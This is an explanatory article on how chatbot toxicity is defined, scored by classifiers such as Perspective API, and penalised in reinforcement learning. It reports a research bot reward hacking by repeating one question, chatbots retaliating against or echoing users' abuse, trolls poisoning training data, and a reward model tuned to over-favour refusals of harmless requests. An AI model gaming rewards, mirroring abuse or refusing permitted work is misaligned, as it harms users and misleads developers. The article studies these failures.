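# Toxic replies from chatbots: how they are penalised in training, why models should not return abuse, and how far classifiers can measure it

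## What makes a chatbot's reply toxic, and how does a classifier score it?

In research on online comments and chatbots, toxicity means language that human readers judge to be rude, insulting, threatening or hateful. A chatbot can produce toxic language unprovoked, return it to a user who was abusive first, or go along when a user insults somebody else. To discourage this during training, developers can score the chatbot's replies with a toxicity classifier, a program that estimates how likely people are to call a text toxic, and penalise high scores. How well this works depends on what the score measures, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of "toxic".

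### What counts as toxic

Much of the research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free service that scores text for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines it as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a ...". Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) use almost the same wording in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, and concede that the judgment is complex and subjective. Google's Jigsaw unit launched Perspective API in 2017 and will switch it off after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

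Under this definition, a text is toxic if enough readers would take it badly, whatever words it uses. The definition comes from comment sections, where the readers are other participants. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, explained in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that her team had people talking to each other in mind, and that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic later used the tool on the output of their language models. The definition fits chatbots imperfectly. If a user writes something hateful about immigrants and the chatbot warmly replies "exactly right", the user has no reason to leave the discussion, and the immigrants who might want to leave are not in it.

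Researchers also define toxicity differently. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, use "offensive content" as an umbrella term for toxicity, hate speech and abusive language, and stress that offence depends on the audience. One of their examples is a chatbot that read out a news item saying that Santa Claus is definitely dead, which is harmless unless a child is listening. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, see little consensus on how to sample comments, train raters or measure results. A toxicity rate from one dataset therefore can't be assumed to hold for another without checking.

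A chatbot's reply can be toxic in its own words, as "You are an idiot" is, or only because of what it answers. "I agree with you!", an example from Dinan and colleagues, is pleasant unless it follows a hateful statement. Many real cases fall between the two. When researchers told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo replied "Heck women:(". The reply contains no slur and hardly any content, and most of its offence comes from joining in with the insult to women.

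### Where toxic replies come from

Chatbots pick up rudeness from the conversations on which developers train them. Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers to make the words that came next in the training text more probable. Developers of chatbots in the late 2010s used dialogue from Twitter, the forum site Reddit and OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles. Insults often draw insults on forums, and screenwriters often write quarrels, so a model that fits such data well will give an insult a fair probability wherever one would have been a likely next line. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) warn in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* that training on online conversations or film scripts often leads to aggressive, biased or offensive replies.

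Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, put numbers on the problem for ordinary web text. They ran Perspective over two collections of about eight million documents each: the text on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2, an early language model, and an open imitation of that collection. In the GPT-2 collection 4.3% of documents scored 0.5 or more on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1, and in the imitation 2.1% did. They then gave GPT-2 the first halves of sentences that Perspective rated as non-toxic, and had it write 25 continuations of each. For 48% of these openings, at least one continuation in the 25 reached 0.5. (This is a worst-of-25 figure. If every continuation had carried the same risk, the risk would have been under 3% each.)

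A further experiment ties the behaviour more firmly to the training data. When Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's training on non-toxic documents only, the 48% fell to 23%. Continuing it on toxic documents instead raised the figure to 77%. The training data therefore matters a great deal, but 23% is still far from zero, and the model trained further on clean text had also learned from its original data.

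Training a chatbot on filtered data does not fully prevent toxic replies either. Dinan and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Cercas Curry and Rieser, in which a conversational model trained on filtered data produced less offensive language but still answered abuse with replies that people could read as flirtation, and sometimes with counter-aggression. They also point out that developers graded chatbots on how human and engaging they seemed, and an insult can score well on both measures. All of these models date from 2018 to 2020 and learned only by imitation, without the further training in conduct that today's assistants receive.

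### Starting the harm, and going along with it

Dinan and colleagues sort the harmful replies of conversational systems by the part the system plays. In the *instigator effect*, the system generates the harmful content. They name it after Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft launched and shut down in March 2016. In the *yea-sayer effect*, the system agrees with a user's harmful statement or otherwise answers it badly. This one is named after ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, which matched patterns in what users typed and repeated their own phrases back to them. The *impostor effect* is serious but has little to do with toxic language. In it, the system gives unsafe advice when safety is at stake, such as a voice assistant's muddled answer to someone on a strong painkiller who asks how many drinks they can have.

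Dinan and colleagues argue that better data and modelling might fix an instigator, whereas a yea-sayer can improve only if it can recognise that the user's message was harmful. A remedy based on the reply alone will tend to miss yea-saying.

Counter-aggression, such as calling a rude user an idiot, is hard to classify in this scheme. Dinan and colleagues discuss it under the instigator effect, and the chatbot does generate offensive words of its own, but the user started the abuse. They quote an estimate that between 5 and 30 percent of what users write to chatbots is abusive, so this situation is not rare. When the user starts the abuse, it is more useful to ask how the chatbot amplifies it.

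A chatbot's reply may be toxic because it retaliates. For example, the user writes "you're useless", and the chatbot answers that the user is the useless one. Retaliation is the easiest form of toxicity for a classifier to catch because it is aimed at the person in the conversation and usually shows in the wording.

A chatbot's reply can be toxic because it agrees with a user's abuse of a third person or a group, whether or not the reply itself contains offensive words. The 2021 ToxiChat study was designed to count such replies. Retaliation and agreement both come from mirroring, a model's tendency to match the tone or views of the user. The model retaliates when it matches an abusive tone and agrees when it matches an abusive opinion.

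A chatbot may also learn abuse from its users, which is a slower process than retaliating. Developers collect conversations with the public and train the next version of the model on them, and the model then repeats the abuse to other people. Tay is the case people usually cite. A chatbot can therefore be civil to an abusive user and still pass the abuse on after the next round of training. Filtering the conversations before training can help with this, but it doesn't fix a model that already retaliates.

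### From comments to a score

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) gives an unusually complete account of how to get from a definition about people leaving a discussion to a number such as 0.8. Its classifier detects personal attacks on Wikipedia rather than toxicity in general, but Jigsaw, where two of the three researchers worked, later annotated comments from the same source for toxicity.

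They collected 63 million comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. In a random sample of 37,611, only 0.9% were attacks, or roughly 340 examples, which is very few for a classifier to learn from. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, written around the time of the block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. The combined set gives a classifier many more attacks to learn from, but it no longer resembles ordinary discussion.

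At least ten paid raters then labelled each comment according to whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. Raters first had to pass a ten-question test, and they lost the job if their accuracy on test questions fell below 70%. Even with these precautions, they disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.45. Wulczyn and colleagues note that this is in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour. The disagreement limits what any classifier can achieve, since there is often no single right answer.

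The next step is to turn the ten raters' opinions into a target, the number that the classifier should try to reproduce. If seven of the ten see an attack, the target can be the majority vote, which is 1, or the fraction, which is 0.7. Jigsaw has used both. Its Toxic Comment data, released for a public contest on the website Kaggle, use the majority vote. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, each comment has six labels of 0 or 1: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack. The later Civil Comments data, from a commenting system on about 50 English-language news sites, record the fraction. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported that between 3 and 10 raters usually saw each of those comments, though thousands saw some of them.

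| Dataset | Source of comments | Size | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks (Wulczyn and colleagues) | Wikipedia talk pages | 115,737 labelled comments | Majority vote and fraction, compared |
| Jigsaw Toxic Comment | Wikipedia talk pages | 159,571 for training | Majority vote, 0 or 1 |
| Civil Comments | News sites, 2015–2017 | 1,804,874 for training | Fraction of raters, 0 to 1 |

With targets in hand, the developers fit a model. Wulczyn and colleagues broke each comment into short runs of characters, up to five long, so that "idiot" yields "idi", "diot" and so on. A misspelling such as "idiiot" still shares most of its fragments with the original, which is probably why characters worked better than whole words. In the simplest of their models, logistic regression, every fragment has a weight. The program adds up the weights of the fragments in a comment to get a total z, and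 squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At first the weights are worthless. Training improves them by reducing a penalty for wrong answers, the cross-entropy, which for target y and output p is

H = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

Suppose seven of ten raters saw an attack. If the target is the fraction of raters who saw one, y is 0.7, and H is smallest when p is also 0.7. If the target is the majority vote, y is 1, and H keeps falling until p reaches 1. A model trained on fractions therefore learns to predict what share of raters will see an attack, while a model trained on majority votes learns to predict whether most of them will.

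Wulczyn and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the fraction of raters who saw an attack was slightly better at predicting the majority verdict than one trained on the majority verdict itself. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless comment. For their best type of model, the AUC was 95.9% with majority votes and 96.6% with fractions. The rank correlation with the actual share of raters who saw an attack went up much more, from 0.59 to 0.68. They also found that a classifier predicted the verdict of ten raters better than the pooled opinion of three other raters did.

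The classifier produces a score, so when a use needs a yes or no, somebody has to choose a threshold. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425, where false alarms and misses are equal in number. At that threshold, 63% of the comments flagged were attacks, and the classifier caught 63% of all attacks. In 100,000 ordinary comments containing 900 attacks, it would flag 900 comments, of which 567 would be attacks and 333 would be harmless. It would also miss 333 attacks. The total is still right, which is what they needed to count attacks across Wikipedia. But being wrong in more than a third of flags is much less acceptable when the purpose is to penalise a particular comment or chatbot reply.

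Other users choose other thresholds. Gehman and colleagues called a text toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher. Coral, a comment platform for news organisations, sets its default at 0.8. Neither choice is wrong, but a lower threshold makes the same chatbot look worse, so a claim that some percentage of its replies are toxic means little unless it includes the threshold.

### What a Perspective score of 0.8 means

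Perspective works on the same principles at a much larger scale. The model that Lees and colleagues described in 2022 processes text as raw bytes, with no fixed vocabulary, which helps it handle misspellings, emoji and mixed languages. It was first trained to fill in missing stretches of text from general web pages and a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. Jigsaw then trained it on 38 million records that human raters had labelled for toxicity, most of them in English. The model produces a single toxicity score between 0 and 1. It can also score particular kinds of toxicity, and the public service offers scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language.

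These attributes overlap but are not the same. Discourse, which makes forum software, gives the example of a user who swears while telling a friend that he loves him. At the default settings, the toxicity model flags the post and the severe-toxicity model does not. Researchers sometimes combine the attributes. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) averages five of them into one toxicity score per tweet. That average may be a sensible index, but it can't be read as the probability that a tweet has any particular attribute.

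Perspective's score for a single attribute is meant to predict the share of people who would perceive that attribute in a comment. According to a passage from its documentation, which a user quotes in a GitHub discussion, a toxicity score of 0.8 for the comment "You are an idiot" means that eight out of ten people would perceive it as toxic.

A score of 0.8 therefore predicts how many readers would object to a comment, not how bad it is. A mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss. A comment at 0.8 is predicted to draw objections from twice as many people as one at 0.4, but that does not make it twice as toxic. Jigsaw seems to have seen severity as a separate question, because it ran another contest on it, which SJSU's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* announced. Contestants' scores had to match human rankings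 of pairs of comments, from innocuous to outrageous. Subtracting a Perspective score from a chatbot's reward penalises a reply for how many people would probably object to it and ignores how strongly they would object.

The forecast also holds only on average, and only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its outputs match observed frequencies. Jigsaw used isotonic regression to calibrate the version that Gehman and colleagues tested. Roughly, this method takes comments with known ratings, measures how often raters called them toxic at each level of raw output, and corrects the scale to match. If raters object to only 75% of the comments with a raw output of 0.9, then 0.9 becomes 0.75. People wrote those comments, so the correction may not hold for text written by a model. Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgment on two samples of 100 texts. They agreed with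 it on 88% of the web documents but on 80% of the texts that GPT-2 had written, and the correlation dropped from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small and the three researchers may not judge as the public would, but the drop suggests that Perspective may be less accurate on model-written text.

A toxicity score also depends on who the raters are. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had separate groups of American raters label the same comments, many of them about African American or LGBTQ people. African American and LGBTQ raters gave measurably different labels from the other raters. "Eight out of ten people" therefore means eight out of ten raters of the kind who labelled the training data.

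Classifiers that share a scale can still give scores that mean different things. The answer in the GitHub discussion was that scores from Unitary's toxicity models are similar to Perspective's, and that 0.7 is a good starting threshold. Whether that is right for a given model depends on the targets it was trained on. As Wulczyn and colleagues point out, a model fitted to fractions predicts the share of raters who would object, while a model fitted to majority votes predicts the probability that most of them would. If 60% of all readers would object to a comment, the first model should score it 0.6, and the second should score it close to 1 if the panel of raters is large.

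### Moderation with a written policy

The work described so far treats each comment as a text on its own. Wulczyn and colleagues left out the surrounding discussion on purpose, so that anyone could test their classifier by typing in a sentence. According to TensorFlow's description of the data, the Civil Comments raters did not see the comment that each reply was answering. Jigsaw later had a small subset of about 10,000 comments labelled with that context visible. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that people judge a higher proportion of comments toxic when they can see the context. A classifier that receives only a chatbot's reply, such as "I agree with you!", cannot tell whether the chatbot is agreeing with a hateful statement or a harmless one.

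Newer moderation models, and general language models that developers use as judges, take a written policy and the whole conversation as input. The policy might say, for instance, that the assistant must not insult the user or endorse insults of others. The model returns a verdict, often with a category or a reason. The input includes the user's message, which makes it possible to detect a reply that agrees with abuse. The developer can also change the policy quickly by editing the text, whereas an older classifier would need new labels and new training. Discourse now recommends that forums using Perspective move to general language models, citing greater flexibility and lower costs.

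Perspective predicts how readers will react to a text, while a judge with a policy decides whether the text breaks a rule. The judge can also give a score if the developer wants one, but a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that eight in ten people would find the text toxic unless someone has checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

A toxicity score affects a chatbot only when a training procedure uses it, and the procedure here is reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the *policy* (unrelated to the written policies above), and it assigns a probability to each possible reply in a conversation. It produces one reply, and a program gives that reply a number, the *reward*, which is high for replies the developers want and low for those they don't. The *update* then adjusts the model's internal numbers. In the basic version, which Saleh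 and colleagues use, a positive reward makes the reply more probable in similar conversations and a negative one makes it less probable, and the effect is stronger the further the reward is from zero. Suppose the model answers a user's insult with another insult, and the classifier gives that reply a toxicity score of 0.8. If the reward is simply the score with a minus sign, −0.8, the model becomes a little less likely to answer that way again. A polite reply with a score of 0.05 would also have its probability pushed down, but only one sixteenth as strongly, so over many rounds probability shifts from the insult to the polite reply.

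## How was a chatbot first trained with a penalty for toxic replies?

In 2019 Saleh and colleagues at Harvard and the MIT Media Lab trained a small chatbot with a negative reward for toxic replies. They believed they were the first to use reinforcement learning to reduce toxicity in open-ended conversation. The chatbot talked rather badly, and its ratings are no guide to current assistants. But the experiment is simple enough to follow the penalty from the classifier to the replies, and to see where another part of the reward worked against the penalty.

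### Choosing what to say, then the words

The chatbot is a recurrent neural network, an older design that processes text one word at a time. One part condenses the latest message into a list of numbers. A second part, which updates once per message, keeps track of the conversation so far. From these, the model computes a probability distribution over possible directions for its reply and draws one at random. This direction is a list of 600 numbers, which Saleh and colleagues call z. A last part turns z into a sentence of up to 30 words, picking each word from a vocabulary of 20,000. Nobody can read z directly, but it roughly determines the kind of reply before the model picks the first word.

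Saleh and colleagues first trained this model by imitation on 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual chat, which gave them a baseline. Reinforcement learning could then change the choice of words, the choice of z, or both. Earlier work on open-ended dialogue had mostly changed the choice of words, which makes it hard to assign credit to individual words because the reward arrives for a whole reply or even several turns. If a ten-word reply scores badly because it contains "idiot", the update makes all ten words less probable in that position. Updates from many other replies correct this for the other nine words, but learning is slow. Saleh and colleagues therefore trained both choices together. They call the part that chooses z the manager and the part that writes the words the worker.

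### Practice against a copy

The model needed a conversation partner to learn by trial and error. Saleh and colleagues used *self-play*, in which the model talked to a copy of itself whose internal numbers stayed fixed. Each conversation opened with a sentence drawn at random from the training data, then the model and the copy took three turns each, for seven messages in all. Longer conversations tended to wander off topic and degenerate.

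Self-play is cheap and doesn't involve the public, but it meant that the model practised almost entirely on polite partners. It talked to a copy of the baseline, which used a swear word in 1.5% of its replies. Real users are much ruder, if the estimate that Dinan and colleagues quote is right. The model could learn from the penalty only through the replies it tried, so it had few chances to learn how to respond to insults.

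After each conversation came the update. Saleh and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, which changes the model so as to lower the loss

L = −R ln π(a | s).

Here s is the conversation so far, a is the reply, π(a | s) is the model's probability of giving that reply, and R is the reward. Lowering L makes a rewarded reply more probable and a penalised one less probable.

R includes the rewards for the model's later replies too, discounted by a factor γ for each step into the future:

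R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃.

Suppose the model's three replies have toxicity scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.8, each reply's reward is the negative of its score, and γ is 0.5. The first reply then gets R = 0 − 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.25. Although it was harmless, the update makes it slightly less probable because a quarrel followed. In principle, a model could learn this way to avoid quarrels as well as insults, but Saleh and colleagues did not test whether theirs did.

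With two choices to train, the loss has two terms:

L = −(αR ln p(z | s) + βR ln π(a | z, s)).

The first term changes the manager's choice of z, and the second changes the worker's choice of words. The weights α and β set the size of these changes. The formula allows a different reward at each level, but Saleh and colleagues used the same rewards for both.

### The penalty and the drop in swearing

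The toxicity score came from a classifier that combines Naive Bayes with logistic regression. Roughly, Naive Bayes compares how often each word appears in toxic and in harmless comments, and logistic regression then weights these comparisons. Saleh and colleagues trained the classifier on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's Toxic Comment contest. As the reward, they used the negative of its estimated probability that a reply was toxic.

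Toxicity fell well below the baseline, and it fell just as far when Saleh and colleagues applied REINFORCE to the words alone as when they trained both levels. For repetition and similarity, training both levels worked better. They attribute this to toxicity depending more closely on the choice of words, whereas detecting repetition requires looking at the whole sentence. That seems right for toxicity as this classifier measures it, but it would be wrong for a reply such as "I agree with you!" after a hateful remark, where no single word is toxic.

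As a further check, Saleh and colleagues gave the models the 10,000 messages in their test set and counted replies with swear words. For the baseline model, 1.5% of replies (about 150) contained them. After training against toxicity, the rate was less than a third of that (fewer than 50 replies).

Counting swear words is a less independent check on the classifier than it looks. The Hugging Face dataset card *JigsawToxicityPred* says that comments containing swearing or insults are likely to be classed as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. A classifier trained on such data will rely heavily on swear words, so counting them measures much the same thing. The count does rule out the possibility that the model lowered its toxicity score while swearing as much as before, but it doesn't show whether insults without swearing, such as "nobody would miss you", also became rarer.

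### What people thought of the bots

A chatbot that never swears may still be unpleasant to talk to, so Saleh and colleagues recruited 100 crowd workers to chat with the bots. They used neural.chat, a website that Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues had built for *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019). Until then, researchers had usually shown raters a single reply on its own, which can be misleading. For example, one of Ghandeharioun and colleagues' bots answered "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which looks like a graceful reply to a rude remark, but in a live chat it said "i'm sorry" over and over.

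The workers chatted for at least three turns with each bot and then rated it from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity and how well its replies followed from what they had written. In the first comparison, Saleh and colleagues trained each bot on one reward only. The table gives the sum of the four ratings, out of 28. (The totals printed in the paper are between 1.2 and 1.6 points lower than the ratings add up to. They also put the two sentiment bots the other way round, but the order is otherwise the same.)

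| Reward | Trained on words only | Trained on both levels |
|---|---|---|
| Resembling the user's message | 13.50 | 12.32 |
| Positive sentiment | 13.68 | 13.84 |
| Low toxicity | 13.44 | 14.32 |
| Little repetition | 13.34 | 14.64 |
| Asking questions | 11.23 | 15.48 |

With training on both levels, the toxicity penalty came third of the five. Saleh and colleagues take the ratings as evidence that their rewards improve conversation. But this comparison left out the baseline, so the table can't show whether any of these bots was better than the one they started with.

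The bottom row contains both the best and the worst bot. Saleh and colleagues gave the question reward whenever a reply contained a question word and a question mark. The bot trained on words only soon learned to ask a single question again and again, which earned the reward every time and got a diversity rating of 2.45. This is *reward hacking*, in which a bot earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. People still had longer chats with this bot than with any other in the comparison. Saleh and colleagues treat chat length as a sign of engagement, but it was a poor sign in this case.

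They suggest that a toxicity penalty is harder to exploit, and it's true that no single phrase earns an unlimited reward from it. But a model can score almost perfectly by being vague, since a bot that answers everything with "i'm not sure" will never insult anybody. The penalty needs to be combined with other rewards that discourage silence and evasion.

In the second comparison the bots therefore trained on all five rewards at once. The bot trained on both levels scored 14.49, the baseline 14.27 and the bot trained on words only 13.84. A Transformer of similar size, the design behind today's language models, scored 12.36 without any reinforcement learning. Saleh and colleagues conclude that training on both levels was their only technique that made the chatbot both safer and higher rated. Its lead of 0.22 points over the baseline is too small to support the claim about ratings. They give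 no margin of error, and in a later study by some of the same researchers, with 40 ratings per bot, the margin on such totals was often close to two points either way. It is fairer to say that the ratings did not noticeably fall.

### A reward for resembling the user

One of the five rewards works against the toxicity penalty. Saleh and colleagues rewarded the bot for replies that resembled the message it was answering, partly because chatbots at the time often ignored what the user had just written, and a reward for similarity keeps them on topic. Psychologists had also found that paraphrasing is part of good listening and, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues note, that people who match each other's style of language tend to have more stable relationships.

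The program measures similarity by turning each message into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It then takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. This score doesn't depend on whether the message should be matched. If the user writes "you're a stupid machine", the reply "you're a stupid human" is an excellent match, so the reward directly encourages the chatbot to mirror the user.

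Take an invented example. A user insults the bot, and the bot can either echo the insult or answer calmly. Suppose the echo has a similarity of 0.8 and a toxicity score of 0.9, and the calm reply has a similarity of 0.3 and a toxicity score of 0.05. Write w for the weight on similarity and v for the weight on toxicity. The rewards are

echo: 0.8w − 0.9v

calm reply: 0.3w − 0.05v.

The calm reply gets a higher reward when 0.85v is greater than 0.5w, so the toxicity weight v has to be more than about 0.59 times the similarity weight w. If v were half of w, the bot would learn to return the insult, even though every insult is penalised.

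Saleh and colleagues gave similarity and toxicity a weight of 0.05 each, compared with 0.5 for repetition, 0.25 for questions and 0.15 for sentiment. Before applying the weights, they standardised each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The comparison between the two replies therefore depends on how much the scores vary. The calm reply is better by 1 on toxicity and worse by 0.59 on similarity, so it comes out ahead on these two rewards as long as the standard deviation of toxicity scores is less than 1.7 times that of similarity scores.

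In self-play, the toxicity penalty very probably outweighed the similarity reward for echoing an insult. Nearly all replies were harmless, so toxicity scores would have varied little, and an insult would have been many standard deviations above the mean. If toxicity had a standard deviation of 0.1 and similarity one of 0.2, the echo would lose 8.5 units on toxicity and gain only 2.5 on similarity. In conversations full of abuse, toxicity scores would vary much more. If their standard deviation were 0.4, the echo would lose about 2.1 units and still gain 2.5, for a net reward. Standardising the scores therefore weakens the penalty as toxic replies become more common, which developers are unlikely to want.

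The remaining rewards do not clearly correct this. The sentiment reward favours the calm reply, but the repetition penalty applies only to words that the bot itself has used before, so repeating the user's insult does not trigger it. "What is wrong with you, idiot?" would also earn the question reward, because it has a question word and a question mark.

Better weights can deal with insulting echoes but not polite ones. If the user writes something contemptuous about immigrants and the bot replies "yes, most people feel that way about them", the classifier may well give that reply the same toxicity score, 0.05, as a calm objection. The toxicity terms then cancel out, and the reply that is more similar to the user's message scores higher overall at any positive weight on similarity.

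Saleh and colleagues did not count how often their bots echoed abuse, so their results don't show how much harm the similarity reward did. The reward did not clearly help much either. Among the bots trained on both levels, the one trained on similarity got the lowest ratings, including for how well its replies followed from the user's message.

### "You're cute"

Saleh and colleagues print two short chats in which a user insults the bot they trained only to avoid toxicity. In one, the user writes "you're so stupid" and the bot answers "you're cute". The user then writes "i hate you", and the bot replies "but i don't know why".

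"You're cute" is close to ideal by the measure used to train the bot, since it contains no insult, threat or obscenity and doesn't return the abuse. But it is a doubtful reply to someone who has just been abusive, because it can come across as flirtation or condescension and ignores whatever made the user angry. These problems didn't affect the penalty because the classifier received only the reply.

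In the other chat, the bot's replies are even less relevant. When the user says "you're an idiot", the bot replies that it is in its sunroom a lot and that this is a big deal to it. The user calls this stupid, and the bot says it is sorry that the user "had to go through that", which is kind but doesn't fit the conversation. The sunroom also appears in the chats that Saleh and colleagues print from the bot trained on positive sentiment, so it was probably a stock phrase that both bots used.

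Two samples can't establish how the bot usually behaved, and a model this limited often talked nonsense to friendly users too. But the samples are consistent with how the penalty works. Penalising insults makes them less probable and spreads that probability over whatever else the model might have said. It doesn't favour an apology, a boundary or an offer of help over a compliment or a remark about a sunroom. If developers want a particular kind of reply to abuse, they have to reward it or show the model examples of it.

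### Learning from real users, but not live

A copy of the model is a poor substitute for a human user. In a parallel project, several of the same researchers trained chatbots on conversations with real users. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) described a first version that used 14,232 pairs of user message and reply. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) described a repeat of the work with about three times as many pairs.

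The researchers used *offline* reinforcement learning so that the chatbot would not learn while it was talking to the public. A model that updates itself live can pick up harmful behaviour and use it on the next person before anyone notices, and they cite Microsoft's Tay as a warning. They put more than 40 older chatbots on the website, recorded the conversations, stopped adding to the dataset, trained new models on it and tested those before release. At every stage, someone can check the data going in or the replies coming out.

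The data can still be harmful when a chatbot learns offline. Jaques and colleagues inferred grades from how users reacted, rather than asking them to grade every reply. The reactions they used included cheerful wording and laughter, which they detected by looking for strings such as "ha" and "lol". This is sensible when the user means well, but if a bot produces a slur and the user types "lol", the slur counts as a successful joke and training makes the bot more likely to use it with any user.

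The researchers collected 46,061 pairs. Before training, they removed single-character replies, profanity and invalid input, which left 45,179. The 882 discarded pairs are 1.9% of the total, and the researchers don't report how many were profane. They describe the cleaning as important for keeping undesirable human behaviour out of what the algorithm learns, but they did not train a second model on the uncleaned data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

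The filter mattered more here than it would have for Saleh and colleagues, because the 2020 bots had no toxicity penalty. Jaques and colleagues measured toxicity with the same classifier but left it out of the final rewards, which they chose mainly by checking which scores were higher for replies that users had upvoted than for replies they had downvoted. The final rewards did include two measures of similarity to the user, each with a weight of 0.15. In the example of the insulting echo and the calm reply, the echo would score higher on similarity and lose nothing for toxicity. Only the sentiment rewards, weighted at 0.10 each, would favour the calm reply.

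There was one further restraint, the *KL term*, a cost for moving away from the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. If p is the probability that the original model gives to a word and π is the probability that the new model gives to it, the new model receives, along with its reward for choosing that word, the amount

ln p − ln π.

If the new model has doubled a word's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, this comes to −0.69. The term matters a great deal in offline training, because the algorithm tends to overestimate how good rare replies are, and the model can't try them out to correct the error. Bots trained with the term kept to recognisable English, while one trained without it filled its replies to the maximum length with phrases like "where did you say to me?".

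The KL term penalises departures from the original model, so it helps preserve that model's tone, polite or rude, as well as its grammar. Eliminating a kind of reply that had probability q requires a KL divergence of at least −ln(1 − q), so the penalty is largest in conversations where the original model was most likely to reply abusively. If the original model swears in 1.5% of its replies, eliminating swearing requires a divergence of only 0.015. If it answers a certain insult with another insult 60% of the time, eliminating those replies requires 0.92.

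Jaques and colleagues had not set out to reward politeness, but all the resulting bots used more cheerful and supportive language, presumably because users had responded well to it. The bots were also repetitive, and people liked them less than the model they started from. On five ratings with a combined maximum of 35, the baseline got 16.03, and the best of the bots trained on the combined rewards got 12.18. Bots trained with the KL term on a single reward did better, but the best of them, which was trained to avoid repetition, got only 15.48. Jaques and colleagues suspect that they had too little data, and that the bots had settled on a narrow range of remarks that users had liked.

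Whether a model learns politeness from users' reactions depends on who the users are. These users were mostly friendly, but if they had enjoyed slurs, the same method would have taught the model to use them just as efficiently.

### Whose conversations to leave out

A profanity filter is a crude way to keep abusive users from teaching a chatbot, because it also removes friendly users who swear and misses abusive users who don't. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tried judging the user as well as the message. They reasoned that people who try to corrupt a chatbot rarely stop at one message, so a user's suspicious history is evidence about their next message.

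Ju and colleagues tested this on a safety classifier, not a chatbot. Simulated users supplied about ten messages each, labelled safe or unsafe. Half the users were helpers, who labelled correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The classifier's error rate was 4% with only helpers and rose to 31% when it was trained on everyone's messages. The researchers then trained models on part of the data and used them to predict the labels in the rest. Removing single messages whose label disagreed with the prediction brought the error down to 19%. Removing every message from users whose labels disagreed too often gave 23%. Doing both gave 12%, not far from the 8% they got by removing exactly the corrupted labels.

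The method failed against "gaslight trolls", who write only unsafe messages, avoid obvious bad language and mark everything as safe. Training on all the data gave an error of 21%, and the combined filter raised this to 28%. This case is the most like a public chatbot. Ordinary users don't label their messages, so a developer who simply trains on their conversations treats everything as safe.

Ju and colleagues looked at a public chatbot, Meta's BlenderBot 3. Crowd workers judged 31% of a sample of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about 13% of the sample, to be rude or inappropriate. Filtering by user improved the detection of trolls in these real conversations too. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the report on the chatbot, announces a plan to use such filters before training on the public's conversations.

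Developers have since returned to learning from users on a much larger scale, with more elaborate filters. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) filters users as well as messages. It drops people with more than 100 conversations, whose instructions often come from programs, and uses a language model to find users who give meaningful feedback. This helps with quality, but a user can give meaningful feedback in favour of bad behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compared Perspective scores for user messages in two collections of real chats. Messages whose replies drew positive feedback were slightly more toxic than a random sample. The difference is small, but it is evidence against treating a user's satisfaction as a sign that the exchange was harmless.

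The opposite error is to treat a complaint as proof of a bad reply. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, which scores replies during training, on about 186,000 user reactions from real conversations. Some users had complained because the chatbot rightly refused a sensitive request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find these complaints and corrected about 572 of them, or 0.3% of the data. Their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal to an improper answer in 28.5% of test cases without the correction and 90.4% with it.

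A profanity filter would have missed most complaints of this kind, because users can object in civil language to a refusal, including a refusal to join in mocking somebody. But a few hundred corrective labels were enough to move the reward model from hardly ever favouring a refusal to favouring one too often. On harmless requests, where the helpful answer was the right one, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

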